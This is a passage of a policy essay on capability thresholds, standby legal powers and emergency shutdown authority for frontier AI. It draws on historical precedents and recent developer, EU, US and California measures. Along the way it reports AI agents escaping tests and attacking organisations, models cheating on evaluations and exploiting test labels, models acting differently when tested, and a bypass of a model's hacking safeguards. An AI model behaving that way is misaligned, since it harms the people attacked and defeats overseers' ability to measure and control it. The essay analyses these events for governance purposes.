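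These tests measured how the model tended to behave, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned legislators against making a law's coverage depend on such contested tendencies. OpenAI's decision supports testing for them anyway, at least before release. But a regulator that withheld a product based on a contested measure would have to defend the decision in court, unlike a company withholding its own product.

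Incidents caused the broadest interruptions, which is a reason for a law to include an incident trigger alongside a capability trigger. However, nobody died in either incident, and lawmakers can't assume the next one will be as mild.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic weakened its own trigger. Its original policy was to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. RSP 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it made the change to avoid slowing its development.

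The reasoning is similar to that behind Karnofsky's escape clause, that a careful company may achieve little if it stops alone. This is a serious argument, and it is stronger if timelines are short, because a pause of a few months could then decide who builds the most powerful models first.

The exception covers almost every situation in which the pledge would matter. When several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so none would have to stop. Anthropic would also have to judge its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Nine months earlier, the Effective Altruism Forum post had criticized such policies for remaining voluntary while the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI.

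OpenAI's framework also has a competitor clause, but it is narrower. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another company has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other company. A legislator who wanted an escape clause could reasonably start from these conditions and have a regulator confirm that they were met.

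By the autumn, OpenAI had voluntarily paused twice, which made Transformer's title seem premature, though both pauses lasted two weeks or less. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer but restarted it on August 28. Each delay gave engineers time to fix a known problem. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet had to stop for months while a rival overtook it, which is the situation Anthropic's old pledge was supposed to cover.

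Anthropic kept capability thresholds after the change. In September 2026, it found that its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, had reached CB-1, the lower of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. OpenAI similarly found that Astra met its tests for High in biology but not those for Critical. Both companies judged their models to be between two thresholds, so much depends on how accurately they can place the upper one.

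### One model, three results

OpenAI introduced three new tests for Critical biology, based on unpublished laboratory data, and wrote in its system card that choosing a threshold for each was difficult. It settled on provisional figures after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, a model predicts how mutations affect a human protein. The threshold was 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40, compared with 0.30 for Sol. Nobody knows whether a model that scored 0.60 would be dangerous, because the test is a harmless stand-in for the ability that worries the experts.

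Other tests quickly became useless. OpenAI retired the two it had used for High cybersecurity capability because models scored too well for the results to be informative. It also dropped a biology test in which models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, because some unfinished versions of the model had guessed from a label left in the test's software that each question had exactly one right answer. A law that named any of these tests would have needed amending within months.

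METR ran into a worse problem in June 2026, when it measured the task horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

If a law imposed a duty at 40 hours, the same model would be well below the threshold on the first figure and well above it on the other two. In the earlier example, the threshold was 16 hours and the danger began at 128. Depending on the figure used, Sol would be below that threshold, past it, or already past the danger point. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule can shift the result by about a year and a half of AI progress.

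A legislature could specify the scoring rule in advance, but the right rule isn't obvious. Cheating should probably count as failure if the question is whether a model can do an engineer's job. If the trigger is meant to catch dangerous models, counting cheating as success may be safer, because a model that gets around obstacles in unexpected ways has shown an ability that matters. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were cheating on a test. Models may also behave differently when tested, which no scoring rule can correct.

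Some thresholds would give little warning even with perfect measurements. OpenAI counts a model as Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if it speeds up progress to five times the 2024 pace for several months. If confirming the second condition took four months, AI would have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the duty began. The first condition could give an earlier warning, but it is much harder to measure.

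### Who can overrule the company?

The companies detected risks and took precautions fairly well in these cases. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 before it knew they were necessary, and OpenAI published a worrying result about Astra within a day of reaching it. But the decisions stayed inside the companies. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders makes recommendations, senior management can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process.

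Outside organisations had a smaller role. The security company Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability and the nonprofit SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology, but neither could stop the release. In its framework, OpenAI promises outside testing only if the company decides a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Even after the summer's incidents, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee.

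It is also unclear whether anyone could have forced OpenAI to obey its own instruction to halt. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations in California and Europe. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had made a similar division a few months earlier. If California's attorney general tried to enforce the halt under SB 53, OpenAI could reply that the instruction was in the Preparedness Framework rather than the document covering its legal obligations.

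OpenAI has since proposed a requirement that would depend less on thresholds. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration for now.

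A developer could not avoid this duty by scoring just below a threshold on a test, and the burden of proof would always be on the company. But the duty would apply to every frontier run from the start, however far away the danger was. People with long timelines accept triggers because they expect them to require little until the danger is near, and this duty would remove that advantage.

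## How have standby legal powers worked in other fields?

OpenAI decided for itself whether Astra had reached a threshold and what to do next. A legislature can move that decision outside the company without imposing heavy duties immediately. It can write a duty that begins when some event occurs, or grant a *standby power*, which an official may use only under a stated condition. Legislatures have written such laws for more than two centuries to deal with hostile trading partners, inflation, fuel shortages and other dangers whose timing they couldn't predict. Some of the powers were never ready or never used. One American president imposed price controls a year after saying he had no intention of doing so.

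### Can Congress pass a law that waits for an event?

The American Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal laws, and under the *nondelegation doctrine* Congress can't hand that power to anyone else. A conditional law seems to come close to handing it over, because the law has no effect until an official announces that the condition holds.

In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could pass a law whose effect depended on a later finding by the president. The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. If the president found that a country exporting these goods charged unreasonable duties on American products, he had to suspend the exemption for that country, and rates Congress had already set would apply. Importers seeking refunds, including Marshall Field & Co., argued that Congress had let the president make tax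 law. Justice Harlan wrote that Congress had made the law itself when it provided for the suspension "upon a named contingency". He called the president a "mere agent" who established whether the contingency had occurred. Two justices disagreed. Harlan cited a century of similar statutes, including an embargo power from 1794 and a ban on importing cattle that officials could lift once there was no danger of disease.

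*J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) concerned a law in which Congress told the president to adjust import duties to match the difference between American and foreign production costs, which is hard to measure and keeps changing. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued over the increase. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the importer. It held that Congress may let an official decide when a law takes effect if the timing depends on future conditions, and may also leave him some judgement, provided it lays down an "intelligible principle" for him to follow.

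The tariff law had much of what a law with an AI trigger would need. An expert commission had to investigate and hear the affected companies before the president could act. He could change a duty by no more than 50 percent, the change took effect after 30 days, and he had to reverse it if the difference in costs that justified it disappeared.

The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes under the nondelegation doctrine, both in 1935, according to *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a comment in the Harvard Law Review. The comment discusses a case about a law that told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money from telecommunications companies to subsidise services for poor and rural customers, without any numerical limit. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld the scheme six to three under the old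 test, disappointing people who had hoped it would revive the doctrine. It also accepted that the FCC could update the list of subsidised services as technology changed, because the statute set standards for what could go on it. An AI law that lets an agency revise the definition of a frontier model could probably rely on the same reasoning.

A separate rule limits what powers Congress can give private bodies, which matters if a law depends on an organisation like METR to measure a model's abilities. In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the others. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) recounts, four years later it approved a scheme in which producers only recommended prices to a federal commission. The Court upheld the FCC's scheme for the same reason. A private company prepares the financial projections, and the FCC reviews them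 and can revise them. The FCC then has 14 days to make further changes before the projections count as approved. Similarly, a private tester could supply the measurements for an AI trigger while an agency kept the final decision. Enforcement by a private body is legally riskier. The Congressional Research Service reports that appeals courts have divided over a private authority that helps enforce safety and doping rules in horse racing.

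Vague wording is now probably a greater legal danger than delegation itself. A 1977 law lets the president "regulate" imports during a national emergency, and Donald Trump used it to impose tariffs on nearly every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that the law gave him no power to impose tariffs. Three of them also relied on the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts expect clear wording before they accept that Congress gave away a power of great economic or political importance, and they saw no exception for emergency laws. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court's 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026) describes the doctrine as "more tenuous" after the case. Whatever happens to the doctrine, if Congress wants someone to be able to halt an AI training run,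 it should say so explicitly.

These decisions concern Congress. State legislatures must satisfy their own states' constitutions, but many state courts have made a similar distinction. The *Hampton* opinion drew on rulings in Ohio and Minnesota.

### Five powers compared

Five well-documented cases differ in who decides and how much room that person has.

| Power | Condition | Who decides | What follows | How it ends |
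|---|---|---|---|---|
| US price controls, 1970 | None beyond the president's own judgement | The president | Limits on prices, rents, wages and salaries | The president lifts them, or the act expires |
| US gasoline rationing, after 1979 | A 20 percent shortage | The president, subject to Congress | Rationing under a plan written in advance | The government never started it |
| Countercyclical capital buffer | Unusually high risk of future bank losses | Financial regulators | Banks must hold more capital | Regulators lower the requirement |
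| Stock-market trading halts | A set percentage move in a share index | Nobody, because the rule is automatic | Trading stops | After 15 minutes, or the next trading day |
| International health emergency | A serious outbreak that threatens other countries | The head of the World Health Organization | An alert and non-binding advice | The head of the organisation declares it over |

### Price controls that the president did not want

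The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 allowed the president to issue "such orders as he may deem appropriate" to stabilise prices and wages. Inflation was rising, and *Time* described the act as part of a "cat-and-mouse game" between Congress and Richard Nixon. Nixon signed the bill only because it also extended another law he needed, and he repeated that he did not intend to use the power. *Economic Stabilization Act 84 Stat. 799 (1970)* (Murphy, 1986) recounts that he told Congress that if it wanted controls, it should "face up to its responsibilities" and make them mandatory.

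Nixon had a point, because a standby power can let legislators look decisive while someone else takes the blame. His authority over wages and prices also came with no condition by which the public could judge when he should use it. In early 1971, his Treasury secretary told Congress that the president was still uninterested in controls but would accept a renewal of the authority (Financial History, 2021). According to the Economic Report of the President (1972), the administration first used it that year to restrain wages and prices in construction. In August, as his economic policies grew more unpopular, Nixon froze wages, prices and rents across the country for 90 days.

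The meat cutters' union sued in September, arguing that Congress could not delegate such a power. Financial History calls the suit the most serious legal threat to the programme, but a federal court rejected it in October. Nixon had announced a 90-day freeze, but some controls continued until the act expired in 1974, about 32 months after the freeze began. Congress had extended the act twice at his request. When it lapsed, Nixon expressed "disappointment and regret" because he wanted to keep controls on medical care and construction.

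An official's reluctance to use a power is therefore a poor safeguard against overuse. Nixon probably meant what he said in 1970, but the power was still available when his political situation changed. Once his administration had built a system around it, he found reasons to keep it.

### A rationing plan that was four years late

After the 1973 oil embargo, Congress wanted the government to be ready to ration gasoline in the next shortage. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 required a plan by June 1976. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Department of Energy's Development of Contingency Plans* (1978) that the department had sent Congress nothing nearly two years after the deadline. In March 1979, GAO testified that the department had no plan it could put into effect quickly. By then the revolution in Iran had already disrupted oil supplies.

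President Carter sent Congress a standby gasoline rationing plan on March 1, 1979, after officials considered more than 1,100 public comments, according to Carter (1979), *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Message to the Congress Transmitting the Plan*. The Senate approved it in May, but the House voted it down. In 1975, the House had rejected, by 231 votes to 155, an amendment that would have let a plan stand unless either chamber objected (Voteview's *94th Congress > House > Vote 302* (1975)). The law instead required both chambers to approve a plan, so the House's vote left the country without one during a real shortage.

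Congress tried again that summer with a bill that allowed rationing only when supplies were 20 percent short. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed lowering this to 15 percent for 30 days. According to LCV's *Gasoline Rationing* (1979), an environmental group's record of the vote, he warned that the president would otherwise have to wait for "a truly catastrophic situation". The House rejected his amendment by 329 votes to 93. The bill became law in November. The Department of Energy's *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan* became final in June 1980, four years after the original deadline, but the government never used it.

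In September 1981, even with the plan written, the GAO concluded that the government was "almost totally unprepared" for a disruption in oil imports, according to LegiStorm's *GAO Reports by subject "Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan"*. The threshold that legislators had fought over mattered little if the agency couldn't respond once supplies fell below it.

### A bank buffer that Britain used and America did not

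A *countercyclical capital buffer* is extra capital that regulators make banks build up when risks are growing, so that they can absorb losses and keep lending in a downturn. Many countries adopted it after the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve (2020) says it can raise the requirement for large banks when there is "an elevated risk of above-normal future losses". There is no formula, so officials have to judge when the risk is high enough.

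The Federal Reserve has never raised its countercyclical capital buffer above zero since completing the rules in 2016, as American Banker's *The time has come to admit the countercyclical capital buffer can't work* points out. In March 2019, its board voted 4 to 1 to keep the buffer at zero, with Lael Brainard dissenting. Randal Quarles, the board's head of supervision, defended the decision by saying that financial vulnerabilities were within their normal range (ABA Banking Journal's *Quarles Defends Fed Decision to Hold Capital Buffer at Zero* (2019)). He may have been right, and American banks also had to meet other capital requirements. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a regulator correctly sees no danger or is reluctant to announce that a boom is getting risky.

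Britain's Financial Policy Committee, by contrast, aims for a rate of around 2 percent when risks are normal, according to the Bank of England's *The Financial Policy Committee's approach to setting the countercyclical capital buffer* (2023). If the risks materialise, it can cut the rate so that banks can use the extra capital. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, it cut the rate from 1 percent to zero. The Federal Reserve had no buffer to release because its rate was already zero.

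The American version requires officials to impose a burden on banks when profits are good and nothing has gone wrong, which is when it is hardest to do. The British committee imposes a moderate burden in ordinary years and lowers it in a crisis, which is a popular move. An AI law could similarly require a basic level of security at all times and let a regulator relax it for models that prove harmless. But someone with long timelines would object to the permanent burden, much as American banks would object to a permanent 2 percent requirement.

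Raising the buffer is also slow, since American banks would normally get 12 months before an increase took effect, according to Regulatory Report's *Fed Board votes to keep countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) at 0%* (2019). That equals the entire lead time calculated earlier for an AI capability trigger if AI's task horizon doubled every four months.

### Trading halts in New York and Shanghai

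Stock exchanges use *circuit breakers*, automatic halts that give traders time to think during a crash. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, do so again at 13 percent, and close for the day at 20 percent. In March 2020, as the pandemic reached the United States, the 7 percent rule stopped trading on four days, and the index never fell 13 percent on any of them. The rule operated as its designers intended and the markets reopened each time, but this doesn't prove the halts worked, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

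China introduced its own circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended it for the day. On January 4, the index fell 5 percent, and it reached the 7 percent limit seven minutes after trading resumed. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors scrambling to sell before the market locked them in. On January 7, the index hit the 7 percent limit after 14 minutes of trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016).

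That evening, three days after the system's first use, the Chinese securities regulator suspended it. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports that the regulator acknowledged the system had amplified volatility. The usual explanation is the *magnet effect*, in which people hurry to trade before an approaching limit applies and so push prices towards it. China's two limits were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 between the first two American ones, so sellers could tell from the first halt that they had little time left.

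Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, made trading take longer to settle on a price, and contributed to volatility. Their study covers two days in a market that was already falling, so it can't precisely measure how much of the selling the rule caused. Still, the regulator quickly suspended the rule, which suggests it was convinced that the rule had added to the selling.

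AI developers could behave similarly. If a company expects a duty to apply once its model reaches a certain ability, it has a reason to release the model, or even publish its weights, just before that point. A law with two thresholds close together would give the company particularly clear notice that the duty was approaching.

### Two health emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under regulations that bind its member states. The director-general makes the decision after consulting a committee of experts, and has discretion over when to convene it. This declaration was the highest formal alert under the regulations until September 2025, when amendments adding a higher one, the "pandemic emergency", took effect. The advice that comes with a declaration does not bind governments.

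Ebola was spreading through West Africa by the spring of 2014, and the scale of the epidemic was clear by May or June, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August. According to a report summarised in CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, WHO delayed partly because critics had called it alarmist for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) called the delays "significant and unjustifiable". It also found that travel restrictions had harmed the affected countries, which helps explain why declaring an emergency can be politically difficult.

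Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) usefully criticizes the panel's focus on the declaration. The director-general had convened the expert committee nine times about MERS, another viral disease, without declaring an emergency. Those meetings kept governments informed and produced guidance. She could have held one on Ebola months earlier than she did.

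With COVID-19, the director-general convened the committee early, on January 22, 2020, but did not declare an emergency until January 30. An independent panel later concluded that he should have declared it at the first meeting, according to Medical Brief. The more serious delay came in February, which the panel called a "lost month" because many governments did little until WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on March 11. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the panel blamed a lack of understanding of what the emergency declaration meant.

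Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* gives the panel's verdict on the alert system as "too slow—and too meek". By the panel's standard, WHO declared an emergency eight days late. WHO's use of the word "pandemic" 41 days after that got more attention, although it was the emergency declaration that had a basis in the regulations. A faster trigger would have saved about a week, but governments might have saved a month if they had known exactly what they were required to do when WHO declared an emergency.

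### Should the trigger be automatic?

The case for an automatic trigger is strongest where officials are likely to hesitate. When a 7 percent fall halted trading on American exchanges in March 2020, the halt was automatic, so nobody had to decide whether the fall was serious enough and no company could lobby for another hour of trading. WHO's experience suggests that false alarms make a discretionary power less reliable the next time. In the earlier example, a false alarm only imposed an unnecessary burden. If it also makes officials slower to act in a real emergency, it reduces *q*, the probability that the trigger works in time. People with short timelines would then have as much reason to worry about false alarms as people with long ones.

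An automatic rule can still fail if it is badly designed, though. China's failed even with an accurate measurement, and officials had to suspend it. A person with discretionary power can respond to evidence that no formula anticipated, or decide that a formula is giving the wrong answer. But that person may also act for the wrong reasons, as Nixon arguably did, or fail to act at all.

The gasoline law combined the two. The president could use the power only after a numerical threshold was met, and he then chose whether to use it. This protects against casual use, but Ottinger's objection applies to any strict threshold. If it is high enough to prevent abuse, it may also prevent early action, which is a concern for AI because the lead time could be short.

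The tariff laws offer a better model for AI. Once the president found certain facts, he had to act, and Congress had already limited what he could do. An AI law could similarly require a technical agency to determine whether a model had a dangerous ability and, if it did, require an official to impose specified safeguards. The official would have little room to weigh their popularity. A reluctant official could still delay the investigation, and the *Hampton* opinion notes that the 1922 law had no specific procedure for making the president begin one. An AI law should therefore let someone else, such as an outside tester or a state attorney general, demand an investigation, and should set a deadline for the answer.

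### When should a power expire?

A time limit can apply to a legal power itself or to each use of it. The Economic Stabilization Act kept expiring, so Congress had to vote on whether to continue price controls, and in 1974 it let them end even though Nixon wanted to keep some. Trading halts are limited each time they are used, and end after a fixed period without anyone having to decide that the danger is over.

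A permanent legal power is useful if powerful AI might be decades away, because it would still be available when needed. But the longer a power exists, the less its users may care about its original purpose. The emergency law Trump used to impose tariffs was nearly fifty years old, and no president had used it for tariffs before. The Supreme Court ruled against him about a year after he imposed the first ones.

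Regular renewal reduces this danger but adds the risk that the power will lapse before it is needed. Suppose Congress grants an AI standby power in 2026 for five years at a time, and each renewal has a 90 percent chance of passing. The power would need four renewals to exist in 2050, so its chance of surviving that long would be 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. The risk of a lapse would matter little to a legislator who expects transformative AI in 2028, before the first renewal. There would be about a one-in-three chance that the power had lapsed by 2050, unless a later Congress restored it, which would matter much more to a legislator who expects transformative AI then.

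A reasonable compromise is to let the authority last a long time but make each order expire quickly, perhaps after 90 days, unless the legislature votes to extend it. The vote matters because long-lasting authority otherwise lets the executive replace one order with another. Nixon could follow his 90-day freeze with other controls without asking Congress for a new law each time. The compromise also has a weakness specific to AI, because a dangerous model remains dangerous after the order expires. Safeguards for a model that has crossed a threshold probably need to continue until someone shows that they are unnecessary, while broader orders, such as a halt to all frontier training, should expire.

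### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Preparation is the lesson that applies most directly to AI. The rationing law had a deadline, but the agency missed it by four years without any real consequence. A legislature that grants a power over frontier models should also pay for the staff, require a written response plan, and have officials practise using it. The plan should take effect unless legislators object, since the 1979 House vote showed how easily a requirement for approval can leave a government without one.

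AI lacks the agreed measurements that made some of these rules workable. People disagreed about whether to stop trading when the CSI 300 fell, but not about how far it had fallen. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's task horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. With an automatic capability trigger, that technical disagreement would become a legal dispute with billions of dollars at stake. Automatic triggers are better suited to facts that are easy to verify, such as a large training run or a break-in at another company, and to light duties like testing and reporting. A person or agency still has to interpret capability tests before imposing heavy duties.

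AI regulators also lack past data. Bank regulators can study many credit booms, though they still disagree about when a boom has become dangerous. American officials could compare a gasoline shortage with the one in 1973. No AI catastrophe has happened, so regulators can't look back at how capable a model was before one, and any number in a capability trigger is partly a guess. That is a good reason for the legislature to let an agency revise the number within set limits, as the FCC can revise its list of services.

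The greatest difference is how easily people can undo a mistake. China's regulator abandoned its circuit breaker within a week, and investors could buy back shares they had sold in a panic, though some lost money. If a similar magnet effect led an AI developer to publish a dangerous model's weights in a rush to beat a deadline, no regulator could recall every copy.

This favours acting early on uncertain evidence, provided the first step is small. A trading halt is a good template for that step because it does little harm and gives people time to find out what is happening. The equivalent for AI might be a hold of a few weeks on a model's release while outside testers examine it. The hold would have to begin when a developer starts the final tests before release, because waiting for the results could set off the rush it is meant to prevent. If a foreign rival released a similar model during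 the hold, the developer could still lose customers, who might not come back when the hold ended.

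## What emergency powers over AI exist or are proposed?

The European Union already has the power to keep a dangerous AI model off its market. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents from a company. It can also evaluate the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then ask the company to reduce the risk, limit the model's availability in Europe or withdraw it, and can fine the company if it refuses.

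The United States has no law designed for emergency control of AI. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to much the same effect, and in November, California officials proposed a power to shut down models in an emergency.

### Europe has started with questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. In separate requests, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

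In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers argued that the AI Act applies only to models already on the market, and the agents had escaped during tests. A Commission official replied that the rules would not apply during testing but would once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

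On that reading, the act applies only after the escape, so the Commission could not use it to stop a reckless test beforehand. A company that used a very capable model only for its own research might also stay outside the act's reach until something went wrong.

On November 6, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. She also said the Commission could still open investigations, so October's "investigation" was probably just the first round of questions.

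Three months after its powers began, the Commission was therefore still collecting facts. That is a sensible way to begin a case against a company, but three months would use up a quarter of the 12-month lead time in the earlier capability-trigger example.

### An export rule as an off switch

Earlier in 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no stated threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused.

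On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. In his letter, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. It couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

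Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes two legal grounds for the controls. One is a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets it require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Both were written with exports in mind, and the department had never treated access to an AI model as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether it can, arguing that controlled information has not been released just because a user might later obtain it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal authority "plausible" but the facts "murky".

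Export law is also poorly suited to a domestic emergency. A company that could reliably check its customers' nationality could have obeyed the order while still serving every American, including an American terrorist. It could also have kept using the models for its own research with American staff. The 1977 emergency law that Trump used for tariffs is a doubtful alternative, because the Supreme Court's ruling suggests that judges would want much clearer wording before they read it as allowing the government to shut down AI models.

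On June 26, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, 18 days after imposing them (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Meanwhile, the White House had told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview (Hashim, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*).

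Dean Ball, who had worked in Trump's White House before joining OpenAI, thought the administration was right to worry about these models. But he complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Without a standard, he expected officials to reject every request. The government had acted within days, as short timelines would require, but companies could not prepare to meet unwritten conditions.

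### California's proposed shutdown power

Newsom asked for a more orderly version on September 18. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to examine whether four changes to state law would be feasible and effective:

- placing *independent verification organizations*, state-approved outside bodies that check AI models and safety claims, inside large developers' laboratories
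- having such bodies verify the safety documents that developers must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and testing it regularly
- making companies report loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer

The agency responded with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report that Newsom presented in Washington on November 18. Outside experts Alondra Nelson, Gillian Hadfield, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman advised on it. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) and CalMatters describe recommendations that would considerably change SB 53's approach.

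| Subject | SB 53 today | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Not required | Licensed bodies test models throughout training, development and use |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 48 hours, with more kinds of incident covered |
| AI that helps build AI | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it, and the state may limit it |
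| Whistleblowers | Employees responsible for safety risks | Contractors and former employees too |
| Shutdown | No duty and no state power | Developers must show they can shut models down, and officials may order it |

The state would license the verification organizations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. These organizations would turn the state's standards into tests and give officials their unredacted findings. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The report therefore suggests officials might assign auditors to companies, which would remove much of that pressure.

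To order a shutdown, California officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

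Developers would keep the first responsibility for containing their models. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the state would step in only in exceptional cases where a company could not or would not act. The shutdown "switch" would be a plan, agreed with cloud computing providers, for halting training, disabling agents and cutting off access. Outside experts would test the plan periodically and check that a model couldn't resist the shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

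The second standby power would let the state cap recursive self-improvement. Disclosure of computing power would give officials something to measure, which most capability triggers do not. But companies may disagree about what counts as automated research. If AI agents write a plan and carry it out after an engineer approves it, a company could describe the experiment as human work. The legislature would need to define automated research before a company had billions of dollars at stake in the definition.

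Only the shutdown order and the cap would stay inactive until triggered. Minimum standards and continuous outside testing would apply from the start, so someone who thinks powerful AI is decades away could accept the emergency power and still object to most of the package.

None of this is law. CalMatters reports that legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic's Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 California report, said the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation, but that statement does not endorse a shutdown power.

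Even a quick legislature may be too slow if superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027. An ordinary California bill signed that year would take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house passed it as an urgency measure. The verification system will also take time. Newsom's order sets a deadline of May 1, 2027, just for publishing the criteria and procedures for organizations to apply.

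### A commission, New York and Congress

Supporters of a proposed California ballot initiative wanted a permanent AI regulator. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a seven-member AI Safety Commission that would certify large AI companies' protection plans every year. Companies would have to notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities, and it could delay the expansion in limited circumstances. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) describes a power to limit an expansion if the company's safety plan is inadequate. The commission could also issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm.

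The initiative's penalties would be far heavier than SB 53's, including fines of up to 20 percent of a company's California revenue and prison terms of two to six years for some deliberate violations. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which regulated companies would mostly pay. The attorney general issued the initiative's official summary in February 2026, but it has not become law, and as of November 2026 California had no power to order an emergency shutdown.

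Delaying a capability expansion could prevent harm that a shutdown order would come too late to stop. But the commission would have to judge an ability that didn't exist yet, mostly from the developer's forecast. It would also need enough staff to read every notice quickly, or the limited delays could become routine.

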